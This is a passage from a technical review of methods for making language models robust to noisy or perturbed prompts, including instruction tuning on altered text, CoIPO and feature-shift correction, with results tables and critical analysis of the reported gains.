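| Llama 70B | Clean | 78.1 → 78.6 | 81.8 → 81.7 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
| Llama 70B | All altered | 71.4 → 72.8 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 47.5 → 48.8 |

Alajrami and colleagues concluded that tuning on noisy instructions can make models more resilient, but the effect is very small. On average, altering the test instructions lowered the clean-tuned models' scores by 17 points, and tuning on altered instructions recovered 0.7 of those points. Belinkov and Bisk's translation models, by contrast, recovered nearly all of their lost performance on the types of noise they had trained on.

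The largest gain, 3.2 points for Qwen 7B on BIG-Bench Hard, mostly reversed a loss caused by tuning on clean instructions. Before tuning, the model scored 54.9% on the altered version of the benchmark. Tuning on clean instructions lowered its score to 50.6%, and tuning on a half-altered mixture brought it back to 54.8%. Fine-tuning on clean data caused a similar loss in Aarnes and Setty's fact-checking experiments.

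Accuracy fell in some settings. When half the training instructions were noisy, Llama 70B's score on clean GSM8K dropped from 82.3% to 80.2%, the same as its score before tuning. When Qwen 7B had to answer BIG-Bench Hard without writing out its reasoning, tuning on noisy instructions lowered its score from 50.5% to 50.0% on clean prompts and from 43.2% to 42.1% on noisy ones.

Differences of this size are hard to trust. Llama 8B's 3.2-point gain on clean BIG-Bench Hard looks like chance, because its scores across the five training mixtures were 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2, with no trend. Each score averages three runs, but the clean MMLU scores had a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that each model was trained once and tested three times.

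The GSM8K results have a stranger problem. Clean-tuned Qwen 7B scored 80.6% on clean problems and 12.6% when a quarter of them were altered. Its score then rose to 24.5%, 34.6% and 44.6% as the altered share rose to 100%, though more noise should not help. These scores grow almost in proportion to the altered share, as if the evaluation had counted the unaltered problems as wrong. Alajrami and colleagues don't explain the pattern. If such a scoring error is the cause, the fully altered test in the table is unaffected, because it contains no unaltered problems.

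### Why noisy instructions change so little

The gains are small partly because some alterations remove information. In an example from Alajrami and colleagues, the prompt asked which sentence had the correct order of adjectives. Llama 70B still answered correctly when the prompt contained misspellings, but not when "following" replaced "correct". The model could not learn from training which word had been replaced.

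Another reason is that a model can often learn a task without reading the instruction closely. Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama 8B on one of the three collections with the words of every instruction completely shuffled. On clean tests it scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard and 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% and 56.0% after tuning on the original instructions. The standard deviations were between 1 and 2 points, so shuffling did no clear harm. The researchers suggest that the model works out the task from the accompanying input. If so, tuning on noisy instructions would also teach it little about how to read them.

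They also appeal to Bishop's result on training noise, but deleting a quarter of a sentence is not the small noise it covers.

They tuned one Llama 8B only on instructions without stop words and another only on partly shuffled ones, but tested both only on clean instructions. Testing them on misspelled instructions would have shown whether either kind of training transfers to an unseen perturbation.

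### Perturbing the text in training and in use

Ordinary augmentation alters only the training text. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also alter users' prompts. They want a model to extrapolate, by which they mean continue text unlike its training text. They don't aim to make the model resistant to typos, and they don't test whether it is.

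Their training procedure applies to every position in every training text.

1. Take the words before that position, for example "The doctor treated 350 patients in".
2. Pick a few of them at random, find synonyms and insert the synonyms at random places. The result might be "The doctor treated physician 350 patients in".
3. Train the model to predict the original next word, "March", from the perturbed words.

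To generate text, the program perturbs the prompt in the same way, samples the next token, and adds it to the unperturbed text. It repeats this with a new perturbation for each token until the output is complete.

If $x_t$ is the next token and $\tilde{x}_{<t}^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of $m$ perturbed versions of the text before it, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(x_t\mid \tilde{x}_{<t}^{(j)}\big).$$

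This is the usual augmentation objective, except that it leaves out the original texts and uses the next token as the label. A model that perturbs its input at inference predicts with the average of $P_\theta$ over perturbations, so its log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average. Cen and colleagues instead maximise the average of the logarithms, which is easier to compute and never larger than the logarithm of the average.

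The most relevant result is from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Cen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a small set of Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from web pages, and scored the output with Mauve, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. Perturbing text only in training or only in use did not significantly improve the score over no perturbation, and perturbing only in training generally looked worse. Perturbing in both improved the score substantially.

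The size of the improvement is unclear. In the main comparison, GPT-2's score on web pages rose from 0.47 without perturbation to 0.57 with the full method. In a separate test of different perturbation strengths, apparently with the same model, data and settings, it rose from 0.507 to 0.695. The three runs at zero strength in that test, which should be equivalent, scored 0.498, 0.505 and 0.507. Such small variation between runs can't explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.695.

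Cen and colleagues explain the ablation by treating the perturbation as a component of the model, so that a model trained with it and run without it is missing a part. This is plausible, but a mismatch between training and use doesn't always hurt performance. The models that Alajrami and colleagues tuned on altered instructions alone lost almost no performance on clean ones. The training-only version also dropped the original text, so its poor result is weaker evidence about the more common practice of mixing original and perturbed text.

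The next table gives Mauve scores for standard training and for the full method.

| Text to continue | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, same collection as training | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| Wikipedia, larger collection | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| Web pages | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Both models improved on all four sources, including the two that differ most from the training text, but they improved most in absolute terms on Wikipedia. The method may produce better text everywhere, with no special benefit for unfamiliar text.

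### A guarantee that rules out very little

The theory behind the method addresses a problem from the first section, which is that training gives no basis for choosing between two models that agree on all the training text but differ elsewhere. To measure this, Cen and colleagues consider all pairs of models in a class that make identical predictions on the training text. They define the extrapolation uncertainty as the largest difference between any such pair's predictions on text within $\delta$ token changes of the training text. It ranges from 0 to 1.

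Perturbation in use can reduce it. Two texts that differ in one token become identical if the perturbation happens to overwrite that token, and the models then agree. When the perturbation replaces each token with probability $\beta$, the uncertainty is at most

$$2(1-\beta)\,\delta.$$

The experiments in the table used a replacement probability of $\beta = 0.025$. At that value, the limit for a single changed token is 1.95, which rules nothing out because the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1. The limit rules something out only when $\beta$ exceeds one half, and a model that loses half its input can't predict much. A stronger theorem guarantees perfect extrapolation, but it assumes that the perturbation makes every new text indistinguishable from some training text. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

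### Training on pairs of clean and noisy prompts

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, return to noisy prompts. Their method, CoIPO, compares the model's predictions on a clean prompt $P$, a noisy version $P'$ and a clean prompt $Q$ from a different task. Let $p_t(\cdot\mid P)$ be the model's probabilities for the $t$-th token of the correct answer to $P$. The training loss is

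$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid P')\,\big\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid P)\big)-\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid P')\,\big\|\,p_t(\cdot\mid Q)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% after the noisy prompt, 80% after the clean one and 10% after the unrelated one, and "no" the rest. The two divergences are 0.10 and 0.75, so the loss is −0.65.

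The first term is consistency regularisation, like the penalty on reward models. The second pushes predictions for unrelated prompts apart, which discourages the model from giving every prompt the same answer. Neither term directly rewards the correct answer. The published settings weight the contrastive loss by 1,000, which suggests that training also includes an ordinary loss that the formula leaves out.

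The training data came from 25 tasks in FLAN, a large instruction collection. Each noisy prompt had one of four kinds of noise: misspellings, substituted words, random strings of letters and digits, or irrelevant phrases such as "and 1+1=2". The test used the same four kinds on prompts for five classification datasets, so it included no unseen kind of noise. At least one of these datasets, used for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, was also in the training data. The test may have been harsher than training, because it applied misspellings and substitutions four to eight times per prompt.

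Yang and colleagues compared CoIPO with the base model, ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts, and COIN, an earlier contrastive method that aligns internal representations of equivalent instructions. The noisy columns show averages over the four kinds of noise.

| Training | Llama 7B, clean | Llama 7B, noisy | Qwen2.5-7B, clean | Qwen2.5-7B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 44.5% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
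| Ordinary, on noisy prompts | 57.3% | 54.1% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| COIN | 61.9% | 57.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| CoIPO | 67.0% | 63.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |

CoIPO's headline result is an average gain of 3.64% over COIN "across all noise types". This is the mean of gains of 5.30 points for Llama and 1.97 for Qwen, both of which include clean prompts. The average gain is 3.8 points on noisy prompts alone and 3.0 on clean prompts alone, so most of CoIPO's lead is present even without noise. For Llama, the drop from clean to noisy prompts is almost the same under both methods, at 3.9 and 4.1 points. For Qwen, the drop is 0.5 points under CoIPO, compared with 1.8 under COIN.

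COIN is also a weak baseline for larger models. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored below the untuned model. With Qwen2.5-72B, CoIPO averaged 85.0% over clean and noisy prompts, only one percentage point more than ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts.

Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on clean prompts, so we can't tell how much of their result came from the noise and how much from training on the tasks. In the Montréal experiments on code, clean fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement.

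On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are equivalent, ordinary training on noisy prompts lowered Llama's clean accuracy from 62.0% to 41.0%, worse than random guessing. Noise then lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points more, so the model would seem very robust if judged by that drop alone.

### Correcting the average shift

Clean and noisy versions of a prompt can also help without correct answers or retraining. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) build on the observation that noise shifts a model's internal features on average. Noise that averages to zero can still shift a feature's average, unless the feature is a linear function of its input. For example, if a feature equals $x^2$ and the noise on $x$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, the feature's average rises from $x^2$ to $x^2+s^2$.

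If a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero, a shift of this kind can flip many answers in the same direction. Subtracting the average shift from the score would restore them if the scores for "yes" and "no" cases move in the same direction. If both groups' scores move towards zero, subtracting a constant can't help, because correcting one group's scores makes the other's worse.

A constant correction turned out to be too crude. In 16 of 23 combinations of model, task and noise, Zhou and colleagues found no constant that improved both accuracy and stability on the data used to choose it. Their second version predicts the shift from the features of the noisy prompt by ridge regression. Let each row of $\Psi$ hold the features of one noisy prompt, and let $F$ hold the differences between its output scores and those of its clean original. The weights $W$ minimise

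$$\|\Psi W-F\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,$$

and a formula gives the solution directly. The developer needs clean examples from the task and noisy copies of them, but not the correct answers.

The experiments tested three base models on classification tasks from Natural Instructions, a collection of written tasks. Format noise changed the layout of the prompt, for instance from "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence [I]-". Text noise consisted of invisible characters, markup and keyboard typos. The experiments included only tasks where the model had at least 70% balanced accuracy on clean prompts and lost more than 1% to noise. Balanced accuracy counts each answer category equally.

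| Noise | Model | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

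The low recovery of 20.1% comes from a single task, where the noise did little damage and the correction did more damage than the noise. Without that task, the average recovery is 58%.

The drop in performance on clean prompts varies a great deal. By the break-even calculation used for the code models, the correction for format noise gives a net benefit for Qwen if at least 14% of prompts have unusual formats. The correction for text noise gives a net benefit for Llama only if about 55% of prompts are noisy. Zhou and colleagues can limit the drop with an extra penalty on changes to clean prompts, but they may then recover less performance on noisy ones.

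For longer answers, one method corrects a single direction in the features of a middle layer. Text noise lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K by 34.3 points, and a correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss. The same correction at layer 32 made the loss 80% larger.

These results are better than those augmentation has produced on similar tasks. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, in which LoRA fine-tuning with altered prompts did not consistently improve robustness across 52 Natural Instructions tasks.

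Zhou and colleagues also come closest to testing transfer. They divided 200 prompt formats at random, fitted the correction on half and tested it on another 35%. The test formats were new, so Qwen's 93% recovery doesn't come from remembering particular layouts. But all 200 came from the same family of changes to numbering, punctuation and spacing, so this is more like training on some typos and testing on others. For text noise, they drew new random changes using the same rules.

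They did not test whether a correction fitted on formats also works on typos. It would if both kinds of noise shifted the answers in the same way. Chan and colleagues found differences between perturbation types that give some reason to doubt this, though they did not test corrections.
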